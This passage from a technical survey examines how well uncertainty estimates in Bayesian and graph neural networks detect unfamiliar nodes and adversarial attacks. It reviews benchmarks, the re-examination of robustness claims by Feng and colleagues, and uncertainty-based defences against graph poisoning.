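Removing the abnormal nodes from the graph during training also made the tests more realistic. The sampling baselines use mutual information instead of variance. The table gives the AUROC of the epistemic scores on CoraML. DropEdge means 50 passes with random edges removed. In the last test, the abnormal nodes are those with the fewest neighbours in their own class.

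| Test | DropEdge | Ensemble of 10 | GPN, with neighbours | Energy at several scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld topics | 73.0% | 73.9% | 88.1% | 91.6% |
| Mild noise | 68.8% | 64.1% | 52.4% | 94.5% |
| Extreme noise | 57.8% | 52.7% | 55.5% | 86.4% |
| Neighbours from other classes | 54.5% | 68.5% | 51.5% | 76.7% |

The comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout and a GCN with variational weights. The energy method had the best average rank on every dataset. On withheld topics, the ensemble again did better with its aleatoric score, the average entropy, which reached 89.8%.

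The noise results are not directly comparable with those from 2021, because half of the nodes are noisy. If an intact paper has five neighbours, the chance that all of them are intact is only 3%. High uncertainty about such a paper may be justified, but the test counts it as a false alarm. This puts scores that use neighbours at a disadvantage, and the energy method benefits from including a version that ignores them.

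The choice of abnormal nodes can also make a poor uncertainty score look good. In another test, the abnormal nodes were those with a low PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. The energy method did less well on this test. Fuchsgruber and colleagues explain that many of the other methods benefit from the way they normalize, which strengthens any signal at well-connected nodes. Such a method could separate low-PageRank nodes from the rest even if its uncertainty estimates were useless.

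When the abnormal nodes stayed in the graph during training, GPN and another evidence-counting method overtook the energy method on two datasets. Fuchsgruber and colleagues attribute this to leakage, because the networks had already processed the nodes they later had to identify as unfamiliar.

### Graphs without homophily

Like many others, the energy method also assumes homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. Tolloso and Bacciu therefore included graphs whose linked nodes often belong to different classes. Two are citation networks in which the task is to predict the year of a paper or patent instead of its topic. Documents often cite work from other years, so a citation network can be homophilic for topic but not for year.

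In such a graph, averaging over neighbours can erase what distinguishes a node. Their credal GNN, which predicts a probability interval for each class, counters this by joining the node's raw features and its representations from every layer into one vector. The final layer can then use information that later message passing has blurred.

*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* replaces the intervals with probabilities for sets of classes. A network might give 0.6 to "theory" and 0.4 to the set "theory or neural networks", without dividing the 0.4 between the two classes. The probability of theory is then between 0.6 and 1, and the width of this range, 0.4, is the epistemic uncertainty. To make a prediction, the network divides the 0.4 equally, which gives 0.8 for theory and 0.2 for neural networks.

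All the graphs in the table have withheld classes. Each cell gives two AUROCs, first for the aleatoric score and then for the epistemic score. For the random-set GNN, the first score is instead the entropy of its final prediction.

| Graph | Ensemble | Credal GNN | Random-set GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (web pages) | 74.0 / 30.2 | 72.4 / 77.7 | 84.2 / 84.1 |
| Squirrel (web pages) | 58.3 / 59.1 | 73.9 / 77.0 | 63.6 / 63.6 |
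| Papers by year | 58.2 / 65.5 | 65.8 / 63.8 | 70.2 / 69.4 |
| Patents by year | 48.2 / 60.4 | 70.8 / 60.1 | 49.3 / 42.1 |
| Product ratings | 48.5 / 51.4 | 52.8 / 47.3 | 51.1 / 50.8 |
| Words in an article | 46.5 / 55.4 | 31.5 / 65.7 | 69.6 / 69.4 |
| Co-authors | 95.3 / 94.8 | 86.6 / 70.9 | 85.7 / 74.6 |
| Reddit posts | 58.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 67.3 | 67.4 / 66.9 |
| Cora | 75.9 / 43.8 | 83.3 / 22.0 | 88.8 / 88.5 |

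When each method uses the better of its two scores, the random-set GNN beats the ensemble on five graphs and loses on four. This comparison is generous to all the methods, because a user must choose a score without knowing which nodes are abnormal. The choice matters most for the credal GNN on Cora, where the scores are 83.3% and 22.0%. The random-set GNN's two scores are usually almost the same, which makes choosing easier but also suggests that they do not separate two kinds of uncertainty.

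Simpler methods are sometimes as good or better. On Cora, GNNSafe, which smooths the energy of a single network along the edges, matched the random-set GNN's AUROC of 88.8%. But it relies on homophily, and its AUROC fell to 27.4% on the patents. A method that recalibrates a single GNN reached 91.1% on the Reddit posts, 19 points above the ensemble. The results for Chameleon and Squirrel also need caution, because critics have found duplicate nodes that leak information from the training set into the test set.

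The evidence about ensembles is most consistent on Cora and CoraML. In three separate studies, the ensemble's aleatoric score detected withheld topics better than its epistemic score, by 81.9% to 74.2%, 89.8% to 73.9% and 75.9% to 43.8%. This may be because a paper on an unfamiliar topic resembles papers on several familiar ones, so every network in the ensemble gives it a similar, undecided prediction, which raises the aleatoric score more than the epistemic one. The order was reversed in the 2021 tests on the product network, where the ensemble's variance reached 88.5% and its aleatoric score 82.7%.

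### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar nodes

Stadler and colleagues found that aleatoric uncertainty was better for identifying misclassified nodes, and epistemic uncertainty was better for identifying out-of-distribution nodes. Fuchsgruber and colleagues also found that aleatoric uncertainty was better for identifying misclassified nodes.

This makes sense if most errors on ordinary nodes come from ambiguity, which doesn't necessarily make the sampled networks disagree. Extreme noise seems to cause disagreement more often.

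Epistemic uncertainty detects OOD nodes less reliably when it is computed from sampled predictions than when it comes from GPN. With dropout, the variance was worse than class probability at detecting withheld classes on all three graphs in the main results of Stadler and colleagues. GPN and the energy method, both newer, made large gains in detecting abnormal nodes but were only competitive with existing methods at detecting misclassified nodes.

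### Unfamiliar materials

Some of these ideas transferred poorly to a different kind of graph in *MOOD*, a benchmark from November 2026. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng tested GNNs that predict a numerical property, such as stiffness, of a whole crystal. They trained each network without one group of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, and then applied 15 detectors to the trained network's features. Across 264 combinations of property, network and group, the best detector had an average AUROC of 53.1%.

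To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to separate familiar from unfamiliar materials using the same features and the true group labels. In some cases these classifiers were almost perfect, so the features contained the information but the detectors had failed to use it. In many others they did no better than chance, which suggests that the GNN had not kept the relevant information in a usable form. A Bayesian output layer would have the same problem.

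The benchmark deliberately leaves out dropout and ensembles, so it has no scores for prediction variance. These methods can also vary the earlier layers, so they might respond to differences that are missing from a single network's final features.

A low AUROC is also less of a concern here because unfamiliar materials were often no harder to predict. The GNN made larger errors on them than on familiar ones in only 153 of the 264 cases. In those cases, detectors based on distance or density did better as the gap in error grew. Withholding predictions for the materials with the highest detector scores also removed large errors more often than withholding predictions at random. Depending on the detector, this achieved 14% to 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

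*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, 2025) includes Monte Carlo dropout and measures how well uncertainty correlates with prediction error. The benchmark covers 12 GNNs and 1,375 tasks with unfamiliar materials. A new uncertainty measure had the strongest correlation with the errors in most tasks. However, the training combines dropout with evidential regression, in which the network predicts its own uncertainty directly, so the result does not show how much of the correlation comes from variance across dropout masks.

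## Tests against deliberate attacks

An attacker searches for a model's weak points, which random noise finds only by chance. The main theoretical argument that averaging over weights protects against attackers is a theorem about infinitely wide networks. Feng and colleagues ran the most thorough experimental test, re-examining earlier claims and then attacking their own Bayesian networks. The theorem covers networks without message passing and the experiments use image classifiers, so neither result is about graphs.

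Most attacks on images use the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), described earlier, takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the permitted limit after each one. In the experiments below, the limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

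### Why input gradients might cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that a Bayesian network can leave such attacks with no gradient to follow, because the gradients of the sampled networks cancel. They treat real images as a smooth surface (the data manifold) inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumptions:

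1. The network is infinitely wide and trains to completion on unlimited data. Its loss is then zero everywhere on the surface, so the loss has no slope along the surface, and only a change that leaves the surface can raise it.
2. The surface is smooth, and the network can represent any smooth function. For every network that fits the data and has slope v off the surface, there is then another that fits equally well and has slope −v.
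3. The prior favours neither of these two networks, and the weights come from the exact posterior. Both networks explain the data equally well, so they have the same posterior probability and their slopes cancel in the average.

The linear classifier used earlier to compare variance with sensitivity illustrates the last step. Its second feature never occurred in training, so weights of 1 and −1 for that feature are equally probable. An attacker could exploit this feature in either network alone, but not in their average. Averaging does not prevent attacks on the first feature, which has a mean weight of 4. Moving the input from (0.3, 0) to (−0.2, 0) still reverses the averaged prediction.

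The third step has a gap. Finding a counterpart for each network does not prove that all the networks with slope v have the same total probability as all those with slope −v. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture and prove it by another route. An infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent normal priors becomes a Gaussian process, whose average prediction at an input x is a weighted sum over the training inputs xᵢ:

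m(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K measures how similar two inputs are, and the numbers aᵢ depend on the training data. In the simplest case, K is a function g of the dot product x·xᵢ. The slope of the average prediction in a direction v is then

Σᵢ aᵢ g′(x·xᵢ) (v·xᵢ)

Suppose all the inputs lie in a linear subspace (a flat surface through the origin) and v is at right angles to it. Then every v·xᵢ is zero, and so is the slope. The proof therefore requires the surface to be flat, not just smooth. It works for any number of training examples, but only for changes that move an input off the surface. The slope along the surface disappears only if the loss there is close to zero. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces too.

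Even in the infinite limit, this guarantee covers only attacks that follow the average gradient. Each sampled network still has its own gradient, and the variance of these gradients is generally not zero. In a network of ordinary size, the average gradient is at best small rather than zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient could still produce an effective attack if its sign is meaningful, as Carbone and colleagues acknowledge.

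Bortolussi and colleagues tested the effect on an artificial regression problem whose inputs lie on a line in the plane. In networks with 512 hidden units, the average slope off the line was 0.123 after ordinary training. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampling, it was between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the assumed noise, so the cancellation did occur in this small problem but was incomplete.

It also depends on having the right distribution over weights. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that training networks on resampled versions of the data would not produce such a distribution, because those networks differ along the surface instead of off it. Monte Carlo dropout does not produce one either in the linear unit described earlier. The slope with respect to input xᵢ is wᵢmᵢ/(1 − p), and its average over the random masks is wᵢ, the slope without dropout. An attacker who averages over enough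 masks therefore recovers the attack on the ordinary network. This matters for graphs because most Bayesian GNNs use dropout.

### The early experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested their idea on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 and averaged the gradient over 250 sampled networks. On 500 MNIST images, robust accuracy under PGD was 97.0% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% with variational weights.

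Carbone and colleagues also changed every pixel by 0.1 up or down at random. This reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network on MNIST to 85.0%, a larger drop than PGD caused. Random changes also did more damage than PGD to both networks on Fashion-MNIST. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective, which may well be true. But a network with uninformative gradients is not robust if other small changes can still lower its accuracy.

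Other researchers claimed that a Bayesian network's uncertainty could reveal an attack. They reasoned that attacked images lie away from real ones, in regions where the sampled networks disagree. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that the predictive entropy of dropout networks could distinguish attacked digits from clean ones. It also noted that some attacks keep the altered images close to real ones.

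Feng and colleagues describe several claims that uncertainty can help detect attacks. Carlini and Wagner broke a dropout-based detector the year it appeared, and another study tested only the weak FGSM attack on MNIST. In 2018, Smith and Gal claimed that epistemic uncertainty from dropout helped detect stronger attacks on photographs of cats and dogs.

### Errors that weakened the attacks

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind four papers that claimed robustness or successful detection, including those of Carbone and Bortolussi. All four applied the softmax twice. Attack software for ordinary networks takes raw class scores and converts them into probabilities itself, but a Bayesian network's output is already an average of probabilities, and a second softmax flattens it. With ten digits, a prediction of 100% for one digit becomes 23%, so the attack works from a distorted loss.

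Another error concerns the quantity that the attack increases. A Bayesian classifier chooses the class with the highest average probability, so the attack should raise the loss of that average. The code behind the 97.0% figure instead averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, which raises the average loss. Suppose there are two classes and three sampled networks, and the attacker can make one of two changes:

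| Change | Probability of the correct class | Average loss | Mean probability | Loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

An attack on the average loss selects the first change because it makes one network very wrong, but the averaged prediction is still correct. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction selects the second change, which makes that prediction wrong.

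The networks in those experiments also had very large class scores. If the correct digit scores 200 higher than the rest, each of the other digits has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even if the network is easy to fool. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

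With these errors corrected, robust accuracy on MNIST collapsed:

| Method | Clean images | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-tested | PGD, reported | PGD, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational weights | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported and re-tested figures are not directly comparable because the attacks used different settings. Carbone and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and ran PGD for 15 steps, while the re-test allowed 0.3, a standard limit for MNIST, and ran it for 40 steps. The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% therefore reflects a larger permitted change as well as a better attack, and it does not show how far accuracy would have fallen at 0.1.

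Feng and colleagues also made comparisons with the limit fixed. One of the four papers, from 2021, had computed its attack on a single randomly chosen network instead of the average. Correcting this and the other flaws reduced the robust accuracy of its method on MNIST from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM with a limit of 0.3. Code from a different 2021 paper gave a robust accuracy of 40% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on Fashion-MNIST, but Feng and colleagues found that it was about 6% without the errors.

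Bortolussi and colleagues also report lower figures than the 2020 paper, using a different network and the original limit of 0.1. Under PGD, robust accuracy on MNIST was 86.4% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational weights and 33.4% for an ordinary network. This is the best remaining evidence of a benefit, but the comparison is unfair. Their attack still averages the gradients of separate networks, which weakens it against the Bayesian networks but not against an ordinary network, which has only one gradient.

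They also tried an attack that estimates gradients by changing the input and observing the output. It was also less effective against the Bayesian networks. But if the networks' probabilities were so extreme that the computer rounded them to 0 or 1, this attack could fail for the same numerical reason.

Feng and colleagues then trained networks of their own in two designs. The table shows the results for the smaller design, which has four layers. The limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

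| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

The ordinary network was, if anything, slightly more robust than the Bayesian ones. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller limits, since a large limit at which every network fails could hide differences between them. Accuracy at the smaller limits varied considerably with the random seed and the training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is practical only for small networks (about 100,000 weights here), so its robustness in larger ones is an open question.

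None of this refutes the theorem. Feng and colleagues call the theory correct and dispute only the experiments. The most likely explanation is that real networks, with finite width and an approximate posterior, are too far from the theorem's conditions for the cancellation to protect them.

### Detecting attacked images

Variance or entropy could still be useful as a warning if it were high on the images the network got wrong. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones in steps from 0% to 99% of the mixture, and averaged the accuracy on the images that remained.

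If every attack succeeds, random rejection scores 50. Feng and colleagues give 87.5 as the score of a perfect detector and 12.5 as the floor, which a detector reaches by rejecting all the clean images first. (These two values assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as more images are rejected. Exact calculation gives about 84.7 and 15.3.)

PGD in the table targets only accuracy. PGD+ first targets accuracy and then uses another 40 steps to lower the network's uncertainty, within the same limit.

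| Images | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Variational weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational weights | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |

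The FGSM scores are high, which probably explains why early studies that relied on this attack reported encouraging results. PGD reverses the result. Dropout on MNIST scored about 25, far worse than random rejection, even though the attack was not designed to evade detection. The network's uncertainty was typically lower for the attacked images than for the clean ones, similar to what happened with the node with 27 false neighbours in the earlier example.

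Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a partial exception. On MNIST it scored about 63 under PGD and 60 under PGD+, so its uncertainty was of some use for detecting the attacks even though its accuracy had collapsed. On Fashion-MNIST it scored below 50 under both attacks. A better approximation to the posterior may therefore help with detection, but not reliably.

These scores use the total entropy of the averaged prediction, not the prediction variance. Feng and colleagues chose total entropy because they had found no advantage in the epistemic part. They show the comparison for Smith and Gal's dropout network, where neither total nor epistemic uncertainty detected attacks better than chance after they had corrected the code. The original evaluation had left the normalization layers in training mode, so they used statistics from the whole batch, and each batch contained only clean, only attacked or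 only noisy images. A scaling mistake had also made the noisy images almost identical, which gave them very low epistemic uncertainty.

The experiments are therefore strong evidence against using total entropy to detect attacks on images. The evidence against variance is more limited, because an attack could in principle lower total entropy while leaving the disagreement between networks unusually high.

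An attacker can also target the uncertainty directly. In another test, Feng and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which a network trained on digits should reject. Without an attack, dropout scored 83.9. After PGD altered the clothing pictures to lower the network's uncertainty about them, the score fell to 20.0, because the network now rejected mostly digits. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows that attacks can also raise uncertainty. Small changes to ordinary digits increased their predictive entropy so much that a network with variational weights became nearly useless for recognizing unfamiliar images. An attacker could use such changes to flood a warning system with false alarms.

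### Work since the re-examination

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Feng and colleagues. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) kept the claim of experimental robustness when they published their theorem in a journal, but the journal had accepted the paper in March 2024.

New claims of robustness still rely on weak attacks. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) reports that a Bayesian method requiring little computation resists attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, better than existing models that require similar computation, but it tests only FGSM. On the same dataset, the larger of Feng and colleagues' two designs, trained with variational weights, was 37% accurate under FGSM but only 5% accurate under PGD, so good results under FGSM are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

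*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains networks with variational weights on attacked data, rather than relying on averaging alone, and includes PGD+ among its tests. According to Feng and colleagues, training on attacked examples is the only approach whose empirical robustness has lasted. But they object that earlier Bayesian versions of this training no longer approximate the posterior for the original data, because the attacked examples have replaced those data. Any robustness gained this way comes at least partly from the altered training, so it is not evidence that Bayesian averaging is inherently robust.

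### From pixels to edges

Bayesian GNNs, like the image networks that failed, have finite width and approximate posteriors, so there is little reason to expect averaging alone to protect them. However, attacks on graphs differ from attacks on images. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020), in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, list three difficulties for an attacker: edges are discrete, changing one link can affect other nodes, and there is no good measure of the size of a change to the graph's structure.

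The theorem is of limited use because edges are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an attacker has to add or remove a whole edge, which is a large change for a node with few neighbours. Adding an edge could reverse the prediction even if the average gradient for that edge were zero.

An attacker also does not need the gradients of the network under attack. Nettack chooses its changes using a simplified GCN, and Zügner and colleagues found that these changes also cause errors in other node classifiers. Vanishing gradients in a Bayesian GNN would not stop an attack prepared on another model.

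A more basic problem is that the proof by Bortolussi and colleagues covers only changes at right angles to a flat surface that contains the data. A GCN applies its first weight matrix to weighted sums of the nodes' features, and a weighted sum of points on such a surface is also on it. In a GNN with one round of message passing, a false link to an ordinary node therefore moves the target along the surface, where the proof does not guarantee cancellation.

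A large move along the surface turns an image into a realistic picture of something else, so its label should change. In a citation network, a false link can move a paper's averaged features towards another topic without changing the paper itself, so its label should stay the same. The theory would then offer protection only if the loss were zero everywhere on the surface, which is unrealistic for a network trained on 140 labels.

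In a two-layer GCN, adding one false edge can alter the prediction for any node within two links of either end, not just the attacker's target. An image detector judges one altered input at a time, but on a graph the variance might rise at another node and stay low at the target.

How much a false link matters depends on the degrees of the nodes it joins. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, use the weight that a GCN gives to a new link between nodes u and v:

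1 / √((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1))

Here dᵤ and dᵥ are the nodes' link counts before the attack, each including the link from a node to itself. The weight is 0.25 if both counts are 3, and 0.125 if the target's count is 15 instead. Fang, Yang and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer GCN on a homophilic graph, nodes with fewer links are easier to attack if all false links carry equally harmful information. False neighbours with few links of their own also do more damage.

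Variance could look like a better detector of attacks than it is. When each node has its own dropout mask, nodes with few links tend to have higher variance even on a clean graph. If attacks succeed mostly on those nodes, variance will correlate with successful attacks even if the attacks don't change it. A fair test would compare each node's variance with its variance before the attack, or with that of clean nodes of the same degree.

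### When the attack changes the posterior

PGD on images is an evasion attack, but many attacks on graphs happen before training. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) optimize the graph itself, calculating how changing an edge would affect the performance of a network trained on the altered graph. Their attack, Metattack, needs no access to the classifier it targets. Small changes to the graph consistently made GCNs perform much worse, and some made a GNN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the edges.

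Poisoning changes the posterior of a Bayesian GNN but does not necessarily widen it. In the one-weight model used earlier, nine observations whose labels average 2 give the weight a posterior mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.1. If an attacker reverses the sign of every label, the mean becomes −1.8 but the variance stays at 0.1, because in this model it depends on the inputs and the number of observations, not on the labels.

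Changing edges also alters the inputs, which can make the posterior narrower. If the attack doubles the size of every input in the example, the variance falls from 0.1 to 0.027, whatever the labels are. In classification, the labels do affect the width of the posterior, but a corrupted training set does not necessarily widen it.

After poisoning, the defender also has no clean model for comparison, because every available variance comes from the corrupted posterior. By contrast, someone who finds an unusual input to a trained network can compare the input's variance with typical values from before the attack.

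### Variance on attacked graphs

Two defences from 2020 assume that attacks make a GNN more uncertain. In one of them, Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*) calculate the dropout variance of a GCN and treat nodes with high variance as possible targets. They also adjust for attacks that change the scale of uncertainty on all nodes. If such shifts are common, a fixed variance threshold would not work, because a value that was unusual on the clean graph could be ordinary on the attacked one.

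To connect attacks with uncertainty, they plotted accuracy against the number of different classes within a few links of a node, both for the clean graph and for graphs in which an attack had changed 20% of the links. One attack was Metattack, and the other removed links within classes and added links between them. Accuracy usually fell markedly as the number of nearby classes rose, on the clean graph as well as the attacked ones. The number of nearby classes is a property of the graph rather than a measure of prediction variance, since the sampled networks can all agree about a node that has many classes nearby.

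Shanthamallu and colleagues state that a poisoned graph can lead to predictions with high uncertainty. They run a GCN with dropout several times, average the class scores, apply the softmax and calculate the entropy of the result. Two nodes with the same average scores get the same entropy, however much the individual passes disagree, so even a clear rise in entropy would not show that the variance had risen.

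The random false links in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues say little about optimized attacks.

No known study directly compares the prediction variance of the same nodes before and after an optimized edge attack. The argument that variance can warn of such attacks on graphs therefore relies largely on the assumptions behind defences. The evidence against it comes from image experiments, most of which measured total entropy, and from small calculations like those above. Both sides have little evidence, but the image results make it hard to be optimistic.

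The missing experiment would not be difficult on a graph the size of Cora. To test evasion, researchers would train a Bayesian GCN, alter the edges that most increase the loss of its averaged prediction, and record each target's variance before and after the attack. They would have to report the targets that the attack changed to a wrong class separately from those it failed to change, because a rise in variance only among the failures would be no use as a warning. To test poisoning, they would also have to retrain the network several times on the clean graph to measure how much the variance changes between training runs without an attack.

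## Defences that give uncertain nodes less influence

Some defences use a GNN's uncertainty to change its predictions. They assume that the GNN is uncertain about attacked nodes, so they weaken the messages that uncertain nodes send to their neighbours. If the assumption is right, the damage stays close to the attacked node.

These defences can fail when the misleading message comes from a node with low uncertainty. When an attacker links paper P to paper S, S sends P a misleading message. S may be an ordinary paper on another topic, which every sampled network classifies correctly and confidently. To help P, a defence has to weaken S's message relative to those from P's real neighbours, and high uncertainty at P does not do this.

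### A variance for every feature

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their Robust GCN stores a mean and a variance for every hidden feature of every node. Before the nodes exchange messages, it multiplies each feature by an attention value

a = exp(−γv)

where v is the feature's variance and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, a feature with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with a variance of 2 keeps 14%. If M and V are the tables of means and variances, and a now stands for the table of attention values, each layer computes

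M′ = σ(A (M ⊗ a) W_μ)

V′ = σ(B (V ⊗ a ⊗ a) W_v)

Each entry of B is the square of the corresponding entry of A, because multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant's square. Zhu and colleagues reason that attackers tend to link nodes from different communities, and that the variances can absorb such abnormal changes.

The variances in V are a learned function of the features and the graph. They are not variances over weights, because every weight in W_μ and W_v has a single value. They therefore do not measure what the training labels leave undetermined.

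It is also unclear why a false link should raise V. The network computes the first variances from each node's own features, before the nodes exchange messages. In an evasion attack, a new link therefore leaves the first attention values at both ends unchanged. Later variances depend on the links, but not on whether the neighbours agree. Suppose all variances are 1 in the earlier example of P, Q and R. Before the learned weights and attention are applied, P's new variance is 0.33. Adding the link to S raises it to 0.35 if S has no other links, and lowers it to 0.29 if S has two others. Neither figure depends on S's text. The learned weights could still make V informative, particularly if the network trains on the attacked graph.

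According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, attacked nodes had higher variances than normal nodes in Robust GCN. This is some support for a connection between attacks and uncertainty, but it compares different nodes rather than the same nodes before and after an attack, and the variance is of features rather than predictions. *DeepRobust* (2020), which describes a software library that includes Robust GCN, still calls the connection an assumption.

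Zhu and colleagues report that Robust GCN consistently beat an ordinary GCN and GAT on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed under random false links, Nettack and an attack based on reinforcement learning. Later comparisons are less favourable. When Shanthamallu and colleagues attacked individual papers, Robust GCN misclassified 73% of the targets on Cora, compared with 78% for a GCN, and 76% on Citeseer, compared with 73% for a GCN.

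### Attention from dropout variance and nearby labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues object that Robust GCN ignores uncertainty about the weights. Their own defence, which they published as *UAG* (Feng, Wang and Ding, 2021), uses three two-layer GCNs:

1. The first GCN makes repeated predictions with random masks on features and edges. The variance of these predictions, reduced to one number per node, is the model uncertainty.
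2. The second GCN predicts how many different topics occur among the labelled papers within two links of a node. This number is the data uncertainty.
3. UAG converts each kind of uncertainty, U, into an attention value exp(−ζU) and keeps the smaller of the two values for each node.
4. The weight of an edge is the smaller of the attention values at its two ends.
5. The third GCN classifies the nodes using these edge weights.

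The constant ζ depends on how much uncertainty varies across the graph:

ζ = α exp(−β × range)

The range is the difference between the first and third quartiles of U over all nodes. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that α = 15 and β = 2.5 worked well.

If the range is 0.04 for the dropout variances and 1 for the topic counts, then ζ for the edge between P and S is 13.6 for the variances and 1.23 for the counts.

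| Node | Dropout variance | Attention from variance | Topics nearby | Attention from topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.29 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.025 |

With the variance alone, the edge would have a weight of 0.26, the smaller of 0.76 and 0.26. With both kinds of uncertainty, the weight is 0.025, so S's message has almost no influence.

The topic count determines the result here, and may often do so. With these ranges, the variance at a node with one topic nearby must exceed 0.09 before it gives the lower attention value. With two topics nearby, it must exceed 0.18, and the variance of a single class probability cannot exceed 0.25. These numbers are only an illustration, but Feng, Wang and colleagues give the same α and β for both kinds of uncertainty and do not mention rescaling the counts.

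The rule also does little for P if P is the uncertain node. Suppose P has a variance of 0.10 and all its neighbours, including S, have lower variances. If the weights depend on variance alone, every edge of P, including its link to itself, has a weight of 0.26. P's features shrink from (0.54, 0.64) to (0.14, 0.17), and the wrong word still has the larger value. The lower weights limit P's influence on its neighbours but do not protect P from S. The effect can be worse in Robust GCN, because its attention depends only on the sender's variance, so high variance at P would weaken P's own correct text and leave S's message at full strength.

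### The formula and the tests

Feng, Wang and colleagues justify the two kinds of uncertainty by the law of total variance, which they write as

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A, X]) + E[Var(Y | A, X)]

Here A is the graph and X the features. For a given graph and given features, E[Y | A, X] is a single number, so its variance is zero. The inner terms also need to depend on the weights W, and the outer variance and average have to be taken over W:

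Var(Y | A, X) = Var_W(E[Y | A, X, W]) + E_W[Var(Y | A, X, W)]

The mistake is in the notation, since their calculation does use the spread across dropout passes. More seriously, they replace the second term with a count of nearby topics. This count is not the variance of a label, so the two kinds of uncertainty do not add up to a total.

The tests used Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with 10% of the nodes for training. The attacks were random false edges, Metattack, and DICE, which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. UAG was more accurate than GCN, GAT and Robust GCN under all three. Its advantage was especially clear under DICE, where the accuracy of GAT and Robust GCN fell sharply. Feng, Wang and colleagues published the accuracies only as curves.

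UAG may have benefited from information that the other methods lacked. The second GCN learns from topic counts that Feng, Wang and colleagues computed on the clean graph, but after a poisoning attack a defender has only the altered graph.

Accuracy also fell as either kind of uncertainty rose. This is evidence that dropout variance can help find errors on a graph. It does not show that the attacked nodes were the uncertain ones, because a node can also have high variance if it has few neighbours or an ambiguous topic.

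### A predictor that ignores the edges

Shanthamallu and colleagues go further with UM-GNN and remove the edges from the final prediction. They train a GCN together with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that uses only a node's own features. The training loss has three parts:

- The GCN has to predict the known labels.
- The MLP has to match the GCN's predictions on all nodes, labelled or not, with a weight for each node that depends on the GCN's uncertainty.
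- A small penalty discourages the MLP from being too confident.

After training, only the MLP makes predictions. Changing edges at that point has no effect, so the method is immune to evasion attacks on the graph's structure. Poisoning can still harm it, because the MLP learns from a GCN trained on the altered graph.

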